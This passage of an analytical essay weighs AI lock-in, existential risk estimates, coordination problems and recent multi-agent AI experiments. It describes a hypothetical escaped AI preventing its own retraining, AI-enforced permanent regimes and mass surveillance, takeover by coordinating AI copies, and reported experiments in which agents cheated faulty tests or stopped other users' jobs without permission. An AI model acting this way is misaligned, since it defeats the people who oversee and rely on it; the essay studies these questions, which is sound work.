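share left = 2^(−years ÷ half-life)

Give a reform a half-life of 100 years and a machine's goals a half-life of a million years:

| Years from now | Reform | Machine's goals |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 99.9% |
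| 10,000 | practically nothing | 99.3% |
| 1,000,000 | practically nothing | 50% |

After 1,000 years the reform has gone through ten half-lives, so only 1/1,024 of its influence is left.

Even a small chance of permanence can matter a lot. If the machine's goals have only a 1 percent chance of lasting this well, and otherwise fade as fast as the reform, then on average about 1.1 percent of their influence would remain after 1,000 years. That is eleven times as much as the reform's, and nine tenths of it comes from the 1 percent chance that the goals last.

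Both half-lives are guesses, and 100 years is far too short for some ideas. In his reply to Gloor, Vinding cites Christianity and Islam as ideas that have mattered at least as much as important technologies. With a half-life of 100 years, the first Christians would have only a millionth of their original influence today. But they could not control what later Christians did in their name, whereas Gloor's machine would still exist to enforce its goals.

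### How a regime could last for ever

Lock-in is a state in which certain values or a power structure last for a very long time and are hard to reverse. *What is lock-in?* compares several definitions, including one by the physicist Jess Riedel. He starts with a singleton, a world order with one decision-maker at the top. If the singleton is an AI whose values never change, those values are locked in.

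Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that AI could make lock-in feasible for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions, but not that it is likely. They say earlier regimes ended because rivals invaded, rulers died, new technologies spread new values, or supporters changed sides. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich", for example, lasted 12 years. They then ask whether a regime with advanced AI could avoid these threats.

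A dictator who wants every city to honour him for ever has to record exactly what he wants, and a written law leaves gaps. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a technology they never imagined. Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing a whole mind that later officials can consult, either a simulated human brain or an AI that has learned the dictator's wishes in detail. Even if the copy is exact, its answers could depend on how people explain the modern world to it. If cities have disappeared by then, for example, two copies that hear different explanations might disagree about what honouring him requires.

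The record also has to survive damage. Computers can store several copies, compare them and use the majority value for each digit. If each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting a particular digit wrong, a majority of three copies will be wrong about 3 times in a million, and a majority of five about once in 100 million. This works only if the errors are independent. A fire can destroy every copy in a building, so the regime would spread its copies around the world, and eventually to other planets. But distance doesn't protect against a software flaw that all the copies share, and exact copying preserves any mistake in the original.

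The officials and soldiers who carry out the dictator's wishes must stay loyal too. AI systems don't grow old, but they have to keep learning about the world, and learning might change their goals as it changes people's. Finnveden and colleagues propose often resetting each system to an earlier state that its supervisors have tested, and having fresh copies check the work of experienced ones. A very cautious regime could forbid philosophy, or even stop technological progress. Finnveden and colleagues concede they can't rule out every source of drift. They also assume that people will have worked out how to align AI systems of about human level, which they think is likely with enough time and effort.

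A machine that had escaped human control, such as Gloor's spam filter, would have to keep its goal without its developers' help. Retraining could remove the goal, so the filter would have to stop people from retraining it. If the filter built a more intelligent successor, it would have its own alignment problem, because the successor might have a different goal. The filter might be better than people at solving this problem, but nobody has shown that it would be.

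Finally, the dictator can't have any rivals strong enough to overthrow him. He might reach this position through a decisive strategic advantage, or because the major powers agreed to set up a world government. Finnveden and colleagues think he could then keep it by assigning an AI to watch every person on Earth. In 2022, renting hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour. At that price, watching eight billion people around the clock would cost $700 trillion a year, several times the output of the world economy. At a thousandth of that price, the surveillance would cost less than the world now spends on its armed forces. Finnveden and colleagues expect large price falls, and think a regime could probably manage with much less surveillance.

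If many AI systems with different goals share power, there is no single set of values to preserve. Vinding cites Hanson's view that competition would make the values of AI systems drift even if each system tried to protect its own. But rivals can also agree on a compromise and build AI systems that enforce it, which would permanently lock in the compromise instead of any one party's goals.

None of these steps requires a machine more intelligent than people. Finnveden and colleagues consider AI of about human level, because exact copying, loyalty and a monopoly of force are enough to make a regime last. Greater intelligence might help someone win that monopoly, or help a machine take it from them. So if AI lets a regime last for a million years, this is mostly because AI is software, and a human ruler of ordinary intelligence could use it for this purpose.

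### Whether lock-in is likely

Showing that lock-in is feasible doesn't show that anyone will bring it about. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Karnofsky names lock-in as one of the weakest parts of his case that this century could be the most important in history, and calls his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". Riedel had written informal notes on the subject for him, and *AGI and Lock-in* later supplied much of the missing detail.

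One argument that lock-in will happen eventually is that even a small yearly chance adds up. If the world has a 0.1 percent chance each year of entering a state it can never leave, the chance that it does so is 63 percent within 1,000 years and nearly 100 percent within 10,000. But this doesn't show that lock-in will come when the first superintelligence does. If it came 500 years later, the influence of the first machines' goals might have faded by then, as other influences do.

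People might also have selfish reasons to want stability soon. Finnveden and colleagues point out that AI could speed up technological and political change so much that someone alive today would live through many upheavals. Rulers who merely wanted to die peacefully of old age might need institutions far more stable than today's. Once they had built those institutions, making them last another thousand years might take little extra effort.

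### Extinction is permanent too

Human extinction would be equally permanent whether a virus or a superintelligence caused it, so permanence alone can't make AI more important than other causes of extinction.

A pandemic that killed everyone would leave Earth without people, whereas an AI takeover that did the same might also leave a machine civilization that went on to settle other planets. Gloor worries that such a civilization could create huge numbers of suffering minds. Someone who cares mainly about preventing suffering may therefore think the takeover far worse than the pandemic. Vinding replies that people who settled space might cause just as much suffering.

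In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years. He has discussed the figures since, as Ord, in *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, explained how the risks had changed:

| Cause | Estimate in 2020 | Change by 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | down |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | up |
| Pandemics | 1 in 30 | mixed |
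| AI that people fail to align | 1 in 10 | mixed |

He gave no new numbers, because he had rounded the old ones so heavily that none of the risks had changed enough to alter them. With other dangers included, his total in 2020 was a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe, which means extinction or anything else that permanently destroys humanity's potential, such as a collapse from which survivors never recover. People often misquote the figure as the chance of extinction alone. The headline of *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction this century?* (2023) does this, and so does a speech by the Australian minister Andrew Leigh that the Australian Treasury (2026) published.

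These estimates are one philosopher's best guesses. If they are accurate only to within a factor of ten, we can't tell whether AI or pandemics rank higher. They are still useful for distinguishing the chance of a disaster from the chance that its effects never end.

Nuclear war is the clearest case. It could kill billions of people, but Ord knows of no scientific account of how today's arsenals could kill everyone. A war that killed 99 percent of the world's population would leave about 80 million people, roughly the population of Germany. If they needed 1,000 years to rebuild, the war would be an immense tragedy but a short delay in a history of a million years. But the survivors might build a worse society, and nobody can be sure they would recover at all.

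Ord thinks nuclear risk has risen because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the likelihood of a new arms race. When he spoke, the last major treaty limiting American and Russian warheads had two years to run and could not be renewed. The MacArthur Foundation, which had provided about 45 percent of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, had also withdrawn. A new donor could therefore make more difference in this field than in one that already has plenty of money.

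Climate change has become less likely to end civilization, though it will still do a lot of harm. Scientists used to think that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would probably warm the world by 1.5 to 4.5°C. They have since narrowed the range to 2.5 to 4°C, which makes the most extreme outcomes less likely. Countries have also kept their emissions well below the worst path researchers considered.

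An engineered virus is more likely than a nuclear war to reach every inhabited place, and its designers could make it spread before it caused symptoms. But people already know many ways to reduce this danger. Laboratories can sequence all the genetic material in waste water and look for new sequences that are growing exponentially. Better ventilation and germ-killing ultraviolet light would protect people in offices and schools against viruses nobody has identified, and would also prevent ordinary colds and flu.

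The largest risk is not necessarily the best one to work on. Suppose a team could cut the risk from AI by a thousandth or, with the same effort, cut the risk from pandemics by a hundredth. Using Ord's figures, the AI work would lower the total risk by 0.01 percentage points and the pandemic work by 0.033, more than three times as much. These reductions are invented, and nobody has good figures for the real ones. The effect of a given effort now on the long-term outcome is much harder to estimate than the risks themselves.

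### Stagnation and moral change

If economies eventually reach the limits of technology, the lasting effect of economic stagnation is a delay in getting there. The loss looks permanent because growth compounds. Over a century, an economy that grows by 2 percent a year becomes 7.2 times as large, while one that grows by 1 percent becomes only 2.7 times as large. But the slower economy also reaches 7.2 times its starting size, 99 years later. Stagnation would matter more if it kept people for centuries in a world with nuclear weapons and engineered viruses but without good defences against them.

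Moral change may last much longer than that, especially if it comes shortly before lock-in. Suppose people are about to build AI systems that will preserve their rulers' values for a million years. If those rulers already care about animals, animals may be safe for the whole period, but if they start to care a decade after the systems are built, it may make no difference. This is the strongest argument for widening moral concern before anyone builds such systems.

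Gloor suggests promoting concern for suffering, for animals and for "weird" minds, which could include digital ones, particularly among people likely to choose the goals of future AI. Vinding agrees with nearly all of these proposals, though he rejects most of the argument that leads to them. He thinks greater concern for others would also be useful if people stayed in charge and settled space themselves, so promoting it would help in more of the futures he considers likely.

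The case for campaigning to improve values has two weaknesses. If developers can't align AI at all, human values won't affect its goals, as Gloor himself notes, and better values won't protect people from being killed by it. Campaigners may also be wrong about morality. People in every century have held views that later seemed terrible, so anyone who helps make present values permanent risks preserving mistakes as well as improvements.

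### What else altruists could do with their time

Vinding doubts that Gloor has considered what else people could do with the time they spend on AI. He thinks altruists shouldn't be confident that any of them has found the best way to reduce suffering, and wants more research into what to prioritise. He adds that many leading AI safety researchers particularly want humans to survive or stay in control, so people with other values shouldn't simply adopt those researchers' priorities.

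To show how quickly doubts add up, Vinding divides Gloor's argument into eight steps and multiplies their probabilities. Each step's probability assumes that the earlier steps are true:

| Probability given to each step | Probability of the whole argument |
|---|---|
| Gloor's, as Vinding imagines them (93 to 99%) | 77% |
| 75% | 10% |
| 50% | 0.4% |
| Vinding's own (1 to 40%) | 0.000004% |

He says he picked the numbers more or less at random to illustrate the disagreement. The method is reasonable for an argument that needs every step, but it can mislead, because almost any prediction looks unlikely when divided into enough parts. Some steps also have substitutes. For example, lock-in doesn't require a single machine to take over if many machines can enforce a compromise.

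Vinding says that even a 10 percent chance wouldn't justify prioritizing Gloor's scenario over all others, but that depends on the alternatives. Ord also gave a 10 percent chance to a catastrophe from AI, three times his figure for pandemics. His prediction isn't quite the same as Gloor's, but an unlikely scenario can still be more likely than any other that is equally bad.

Vinding is more persuasive about the conclusion people draw. In *What does a future dominated by AI imply?*, Vinding points out that "a future dominated by AI" covers almost any future with advanced technology. Simulated human brains might run the world, or people might replace parts of their own brains until most of their thinking was artificial. An AI might have as much power as an elected government, or more than any dictator ever has. It might gain that power within a few years or over several centuries, and lock-in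 could follow either way. Someone in 1880 who knew that electricity would shape the next century would still not have known whether to study generators or campaign for women's right to vote.

Working on the machines may not be the best way to influence such a future. Anyone who wants to shape the one system that takes over has to guess which system that will be. Laws, institutions and widely shared values affect many systems at once, so Vinding thinks working on them may be more effective if power is spread out. He also suggests saving money and building organisations that can act later, when people know more.

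People who give AI priority can reply that every long-term plan makes assumptions about AI. A campaigner who founds an institution to protect animals for the next 500 years assumes that the institution will survive the development of AI, or that its rules will bind whoever controls the AI. Someone who saves money for the next century assumes that money will still buy influence. If AI makes one of these assumptions false, the plan that depends on it fails even if everything else goes well.

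This is right, but it supports less than Gloor wants. It means everyone with a plan for the far future should ask how AI would affect it. The campaigner might seek rules about digital minds as well as animals, without becoming an AI researcher. A charity that gives out mosquito nets doesn't need its effects to last a thousand years, because the children it saves benefit now.

### Problems that alignment would not solve

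In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, published by the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that the future depends on more than alignment. They reject the all-or-nothing view that would make alignment the obvious priority, in which humanity loses its future if alignment fails and can use AI to solve every other problem if it succeeds. They expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade, which would force people to make many decisions that are hard to reverse.

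If the last century had happened ten times as fast, the first atomic bomb would have fallen on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project began, and the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that he and the other participants would probably have taken a much riskier course if they had had to decide within 24 hours. Faster technology wouldn't make politicians think faster, though AI advisers might help them.

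Even well-aligned machines would leave people with difficult choices about several things:

- *Weapons.* Factories might build insect-sized drones in such numbers that one large hangar could hold a deadly drone for every person on Earth.
- *Power.* Dictators today need soldiers and officials who can turn against them. A dictator with a loyal robot army wouldn't.
- *Digital minds.* If AI systems can suffer, people will have to decide what rights to give them. Giving every copy a vote would hand elections to whichever system copied itself fastest.
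- *Space.* The first country or company to reach another star system might be able to defend it indefinitely, so a brief lead could decide who owned most of the galaxy.
- *Public debate.* AI could make lies more persuasive, but it could also check facts and arguments for anyone who asked.

MacAskill and Moorhouse add that some of the most important developments are probably ones nobody has thought of yet.

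Their list is a good reason to doubt that alignment is all that matters. It is weaker evidence against the importance of AI, because an intelligence explosion would cause or worsen every problem on it. But the outcomes would still depend heavily on who controlled the machines and what rules they had accepted, and more intelligent machines wouldn't necessarily improve either.

The usual objection is that people should leave such problems to an aligned superintelligence, which would solve them better. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree in some cases. For example, it may make little sense to spend years searching by hand for new drugs if AI will soon do it much faster. They disagree when the problem would arise before superintelligence does. A general could use a moderately capable AI to seize a country, and he would then control the superintelligence that people had hoped would stop him.

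Some solutions also become impossible once people know who has won. Before then, the United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of the world's future resources to a 20 percent chance at all of them, and so agree to share. Afterwards, the winner would have little reason to agree.

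## Coordination as the rival factor

Before he turned to AI, Nate Soares spent most of a decade on coordination. In his 2014 post *On saving the world*, he describes learning in ninth grade how the US government works and finding it full of loopholes that a child could abuse. He came to see war, corruption and many deaths as the result of neglect by a society that couldn't coordinate, and set out to design a better one. His first idea was to let governments test many reforms in parallel and keep the ones that worked. Then he read Yudkowsky's essays, and after months of checking the reasoning, he agreed with MIRI in July 2013.

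A reader asked beneath the post whether this choice depended on timescales. The reader thought that if most threats to humanity were a long way off, helping society make better decisions would probably do more for safety than working on any threat directly. Soares answered that changing social systems would take decades or even centuries. He would have continued that work if he thought AI was thousands of years away, but he expected AI over the same period. He added that a "friendly" AI, one that acts for people's good, would also solve coordination problems, so building one was the better plan even if his social ideas were sound.

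The reader agreed that a good AI would help, but replied that a society that coordinates well is also more likely to build AI safely. The reader and Soares also disagreed about when an hour of AI research had become worth more than an hour of social reform. Soares guessed about 1850, because people would then have been ready to build a friendly AI as soon as they could build a computer. The reader doubted any date before about 1965, because very early work might have sped AI up without making it safer.

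The order of events supports the case for coordination, because a good AI can help people coordinate only after somebody has built it, while coordination can affect whether the first powerful AI is good. Soares's point about time is stronger, but it applies mainly to reforming whole societies, whereas a few companies and governments could reach an agreement within years.

He also had personal reasons. He told another commenter that he lacked the powerful friends and political influence that reform requires. He had used a MIRI workshop to test whether he could do the mathematics, and if he couldn't, he would have given money to AI research and spent his time on reform. By the same reasoning, someone with good political connections and no gift for mathematics should probably have worked on reform.

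### Multipolar traps

Scott Alexander made the best-known case for coordination in his 2014 essay *Meditations on Moloch*. He collected examples of multipolar traps, competitions in which everyone ends up worse off when each party makes its own best move.

In one example, a thousand fish farms share a lake. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each produces waste that costs every farm $1 a month. With a thousand polluters, nobody earns anything. A filter that removes a farm's waste costs $300 a month to run, so if every farm runs one, they all earn $700. If one farmer then switches his filter off, he earns $999 and the others earn $699. Any of them can gain $299 by doing the same, but if they all do it, they are back to earning nothing.

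None of these farmers is stupid, and a cleverer one would only notice sooner that skipping the filter saves money. They need a rule requiring everyone to filter and someone to enforce it. Alexander found the same pattern in other areas, including arms races and scientific publishing. He feared that competition would eventually force people to give up everything they value that doesn't help them compete.

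Real competition is usually less fierce than this. Kingdoms don't always expand until they collapse, and companies keep many pleasant habits that cost them money, because their rivals are imperfect too.

A lack of coordination can also explain too much. *meditations on mot*, a dialogue, compares it with another explanation, a lack of technology. The fish farmers would escape their trap if someone invented a free filter, so we could blame either. Allen, one of the speakers, thinks perfect coordination is more achievable than perfect technology, because people could agree to act together if they wanted it enough. But every fish farmer already wants clean water, yet they remain trapped. If "coordination" means whatever it takes for a group to get what it wants, it is decisive by definition, just as intelligence is if it means the ability to achieve goals.

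Alexander didn't expect people to escape these traps by themselves. He ended his essay by hoping for a superintelligence that shared human values and was strong enough to stop the competition. Soares, who also began with coordination, reached nearly the same conclusion.

Bostrom had already written in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) that unchecked competition might favour minds that worked all the time and enjoyed nothing. The world might even fill with advanced technology while nobody was conscious to benefit from it. He thought only a singleton could prevent this.

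In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. His historical example is the rise of farming. Early farmers ate worse and had more diseases than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people on the same land, so farmers tended to win when the two fought over territory. Hunter-gatherers had to move away, die or take up farming. After thousands of years nearly everyone was a farmer, though no one had decided this should happen.

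Assadi thinks any one of three conditions might let humanity choose its future:

- *A world government.* It could ban practices that bring a military or economic advantage but that people don't want.
- *Strong coordination between states.* Separate governments could agree on the same bans and keep to them.
- *A strong advantage for defenders.* A community that was easy to defend could live as it liked and ignore its competitors.

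If competition always wins when there is no world government, no coordination between states and no strong enough defence, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least the chance that all three are missing. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that no world government forms, a 60 percent chance that states then fail to coordinate, and a 50 percent chance that defence is then too weak. Multiplying these invented figures gives 18 percent. To bring the result below 1 percent, each condition would need nearly an 80 percent chance of being met.

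Competition might not win even without coordination. Many countries, for example, restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and the restrictions probably make those countries less competitive. Assadi replies that this freedom from competitive pressure may be temporary, because people today are far richer than they need to be to survive and technology changes too fast for competition to weed out inefficient customs. If growth and invention ever stop, people may lose both protections.

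He doesn't assume that an evolutionary future would be bad, and he warns that trying to prevent one could create serious risks. A world government strong enough to stop all unwanted competition, for instance, could also lock in its own mistakes.

### Traps with many AI systems

In 2021 the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch described how competition could end in disaster without any one machine taking over. In his story, companies begin to use AI for management. Those that let it make decisions quickly do better, so the others follow, including some whose boards had doubts. Automated mining and manufacturing companies come to trade mostly with one another. People can no longer tell whether this economy serves them, and they depend on it too much to switch it off. It gradually uses up resources humans need to survive, such as drinking water and oxygen.

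Replacing one of these companies with a kinder one wouldn't help, because a more ruthless competitor would take its customers. Critch therefore wanted researchers to study the whole process as well as the individual AI systems.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues made a related argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They say economies and governments serve people partly because companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does the work and generates most of the tax revenue, a government has less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies can then use their wealth to change the law, which weakens people's position further. Each step may seem sensible to whoever takes it, and none requires a superintelligence.

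Oil provides a rough test, because a government with plenty of oil money depends less on its citizens' taxes. Many oil-rich states are autocracies, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is. This suggests that losing economic power doesn't always mean losing political power, at least where people had good institutions beforehand. However, Norwegians still do most of Norway's other work, so the test covers only part of what Kulveit and colleagues fear.

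Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, debated Critch's story with him online. Christiano agreed that the ability to coordinate matters in almost any account of how humanity might be destroyed. But he denied that cooperation was itself the problem, because there is always some other problem that people need to cooperate to solve, which in Critch's story is alignment. He argued that if each company's AI did what its owners wanted, the owners wouldn't end up in a world that was killing them. He also pointed out that the shareholders in the story can no longer collect profits, so they too lose by using such systems.

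Critch largely accepted this framing and said people needed to be good at both alignment and cooperation. But he expected companies to use an AI as soon as it was reliable enough to give its owners an advantage, which is a lower standard than being safe in a world full of competing systems.

Christiano is right that alignment would remove the worst part of the story, in which machines pursue something that none of their owners wanted. But it wouldn't remove the trap, because a fish farmer with a perfectly obedient AI could still order it to switch off the filter. Christiano expects coordination among reasonably aligned AI systems to be very similar to coordination among humans, so people would still have the problems they have now.

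Some coordination problems could last into the distant future. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* considers a world of millions of independent states with no way to make anyone contribute to shared projects. Everyone might want a project to succeed but prefer that others pay for it. Governments have traditionally solved this with taxes, though Forethought thinks new technology might eventually help people reach voluntary deals.

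Christiano also argued that better cooperation and greater intelligence both help people solve problems but bring new problems sooner, because people cause most problems. He guessed that better cooperation was a safer improvement than greater intelligence, but not as good as more accurate beliefs. Critch agreed with that ranking.

### A race between two developers

Suppose two AI developers, A and B, can each slow down to make their systems safer or race to finish first. The first number in each cell shows how good the outcome is for A, and the second shows how good it is for B:

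| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B slows, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. In this prisoner's dilemma, both race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both slowed.

Greater intelligence doesn't help if it only makes the players better at finding their best move. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) tested six language models on four games of this general kind, including a prisoner's dilemma with very similar numbers. When the models played once, with no way to make a deal, all of them consistently made the selfish move, regardless of their size or whether they reasoned at length before answering.

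A binding promise changes the result. Suppose A and B sign a contract under which anyone who races pays the other 2. If they both race, the payments cancel out:

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each developer is now better off slowing down, whatever the other does, because a court will make it pay if it doesn't. This is true even though the developers are no cleverer or kinder than before.

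If there is no court, they can rely on inspections. Suppose each developer slows unless it catches the other racing, and inspectors have a probability q of catching a cheat early enough for the honest developer to start racing too. A cheat gets 4 if nobody notices and 1 if somebody does, so on average:

value of cheating = 4 − 3q

This is less than 3 if q is above one third. So inspectors can miss some cheats, but they have to catch cheats early. A developer that expects its rival to race anyway will still race.

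Repeated dealings can also discourage cheating, because someone who cheats may lose a partner later. With the numbers above, this works if the chance of another round is at least one in three each time. But a developer that won a decisive strategic advantage might never have to deal with its rival again.

The incentive to race also depends on how dangerous the technology is. Suppose that whenever anyone races, there is a probability p of a catastrophe that leaves both developers with 0. Racing alone is then worth 4 × (1 − p), which is less than the 3 each gets if both slow down when p is above one quarter. At the 90 percent that MIRI's estimate suggests, racing alone would be worth only 0.4. A developer who believed this would not want to race if its rival had slowed down. But if the rival was racing, slowing would bring 0 and racing 0.1, so fear of the other racing could still keep them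 both racing. To stop, each would need good evidence that the other had stopped, but the threat of punishment would no longer be necessary.

People may therefore fail to coordinate on AI partly because they disagree about the risk, p. A developer who thinks the risk is 5 percent and one who thinks it is 90 percent expect different payoffs from the same choices, even if both want the same things. This supports the high value Christiano places on accurate beliefs.

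### Whether intelligence makes promises reliable

People who think intelligence matters more can reply that very intelligent machines would find ways to make promises binding or easy to check. Assadi discusses two obstacles that can stop even rational parties from making a deal. One side may have information the other lacks, or it may be unable to commit to a promise it will later want to break.

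AI might help with the first obstacle by carrying out inspections. Two rival governments could jointly build an AI inspector, give it access to both countries' data centres, and have it report only whether anyone had broken the agreement, then delete everything else it had seen. Neither government would have to reveal its secrets to the other. But both would need to be sure that nobody had tampered with the inspector, and AI that is good at finding flaws in software would help cheats as well as the people checking for them.

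Assadi also mentions advanced lie detection, if it proves possible. Critch gives the example of smart contracts, programs that carry out a deal automatically once its conditions are met. A smart contract can move digital money, but it can't detect by itself whether a laboratory has secretly started training a new model.

Tewolde and colleagues added four arrangements to their games to find out which ones work. The models could play repeatedly with the same partner, see a new partner's record, sign a contract about payments, or hand their decision to a mediator. In the race between A and B, a mediator could announce that it will slow both developers down if both sign up, but will race on behalf of a developer that signs up alone. A developer then loses nothing by signing up, and gets 3 if its rival does too.

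Of the arrangements Tewolde and colleagues tested for encouraging cooperation, contracts and mediators were the most effective. Repeated play produced far less cooperation when partners kept changing. When the researchers simulated a population in which more successful strategies spread, the arrangements produced more cooperation. Selfish models could therefore identify the benefit of cooperating, and they often gave it as their reason.

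This is good news about clever agents inside a well-designed system. But the researchers designed the arrangements and the software enforced them, so the experiment doesn't show that the models could have created such a system themselves. Enforcement would also be harder between the United States and China, since no court can force them to pay each other for racing.

Identical copies of an AI model might not need a court to cooperate. If A and B both follow the advice of the same model, each can expect the other to receive the same advice. The realistic outcomes are then 3 each if both slow down and 1 each if neither does, so a model that took this into account might advise both to slow down. This works only if the copies reason alike, and one copy's owner may tell it to win at any cost or secretly retrain it.

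Thinking alike can also be a disadvantage, because some problems require agents to do different things. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents choosing between two services. A group could finish all eight jobs only if at least six agents chose the first service and at least two chose the second. Groups did better when each agent received a different random number than when all received the same one, even though the agents chose each service about equally often overall.

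In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), agents running on one model received the same traffic warning and kept reacting to it in the same way, so the better road stayed underused. Of 240 human participants, 129 averaged less than an hour per journey, but none of the agents did. If most people take advice from the same few models, they may all make the same mistake at once.

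### How groups of AI agents behave

An AI agent that behaves well alone may behave worse in a team. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked five of Anthropic's Claude models to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For each model, either a single agent did the whole job or a manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents, all running on that model.

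The instructions required the program to catch at least 95 percent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient, which was impossible. The test had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 to meet the first target. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and sending one home cost $500, so the average was at least $1,445. The agents had to decide whether to miss more cases or spend more money.

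Teams running on Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, had a catch rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, building a news recommender that avoided misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. More capable models were therefore not reliably better or worse at working safely in a team.

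On the sepsis task, the main cause was diffusion of responsibility. Each programmer concentrated on its own part, and teams were less likely to test the complete program, notice that it endangered patients and try to fix it. Differences in these three behaviours accounted for 84 percent of the gap on this task, but less on the news task.

Asking the agents to review one another's work didn't reliably help, and neither did giving them a group chat. The best remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system and have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work. Well-run hospitals and airlines do something similar, and it didn't require more intelligent agents.

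The agents in that experiment at least had the same goals. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that worked for different people. It compared teams of separate agents with a single coordinator that served everyone, using 77 invented scenarios in which users shared a limited resource, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar.

In the scenarios with a shared computing budget, a coordinator running on Claude Opus 5 achieved 64 percent of the best possible result. Separate agents achieved 30 percent when they could message one another and 7 percent when they couldn't. As groups grew from four to sixteen agents, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66 to 10 percent. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did.

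Some failures had simple causes, such as an agent ordering too early. When personal assistants had to place a group order, one user's special request almost always reached the agent placing the order, but it arrived in time to be taken into account in only 47 to 67 percent of cases. Paliskara and colleagues repeated runs in which Opus 5 agents had failed, both with and without a check that stopped any agent from ordering until it had read its messages. The repeated runs succeeded 73 percent of the time with the check and about 46 percent of the time without it.

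The coordinator's success is weak support for Bostrom's case for a singleton, because the coordinator knew everyone's wishes and had no interests of its own, which isn't true of any world government people might set up. Teams could also succeed without a coordinator. In the clinic, better instructions raised the success rate of separate Opus 5 agents from 70.5 to 95.3 percent, above the coordinator's 84.3 percent.

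Agents can also influence one another without making any agreement. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems that included a faulty test, which a correct program would fail. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault, while a dishonest one could break the instructions by writing code designed to pass the faulty test.

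When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Among agents who saw in a record of their teammates' work that the system had accepted a cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats only partly prevented this. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34 percent of the agents who saw them in the record still cheated.

Vaid also arranged agents in networks of 256, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. When honest agents posted warnings, cheating on the first problem reached 12 percent after three rounds, instead of 30 percent. On the second problem, nobody cheated.

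Vaid suggests that agents treated an accepted cheat as permission, though the cheat also showed them how to pass a test they couldn't pass honestly. The same kind of copying helped humans build up their culture, but a group that learns quickly from its members can learn bad habits just as quickly. This isn't inevitable, since Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a teammate's cheat accepted.

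These experiments are some evidence against the idea that clever machines will naturally coordinate well, but they don't show that machines can't learn to. Paliskara and colleagues note that many agents worked together on OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, and developers can train future systems for teamwork. Most of the failures were also easy to fix once researchers knew the cause.

Better coordination wouldn't always be good for people. Karnofsky's millions of AI copies could take control only if they worked together, so poor coordination among AI systems gives humans some protection. A company that trains its agents to cooperate makes them more useful, but may also make them more dangerous if their goals ever conflict with their owners'.

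### Pauses and treaties

Soares gave up social reform in 2013 partly because it would take too long. But he and Yudkowsky now want a worldwide halt, which makes coordination the immediate task even for the people who believe most strongly in the power of intelligence.

A halt is a much narrower goal than a better-organised society. Countries that don't trust each other in general or agree about democracy could still take part, but they would have to agree on what to forbid and be able to see whether anyone was doing it. The most advanced AI systems need very large numbers of specialised chips, which are easier to find than a few programmers with a new idea.

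But limits on chips would have to become stricter over time. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, a project that needs 27,000 chips today would need only 1,000 in three years. Inspectors would have to find smaller and smaller projects as a halt went on, unless the halt also restricted research on algorithms.

Earlier treaties show how much inspections matter. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no system of inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons programme after signing it. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's sites and destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles by 1991. A forbidden AI training run would be harder to identify than a missile, because the chips it uses can also run harmless software.

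Voluntary restraint has a poor record so far. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute used an open letter to ask developers to pause training the most powerful systems for at least six months. Thousands of people signed the letter, but no leading developer paused.

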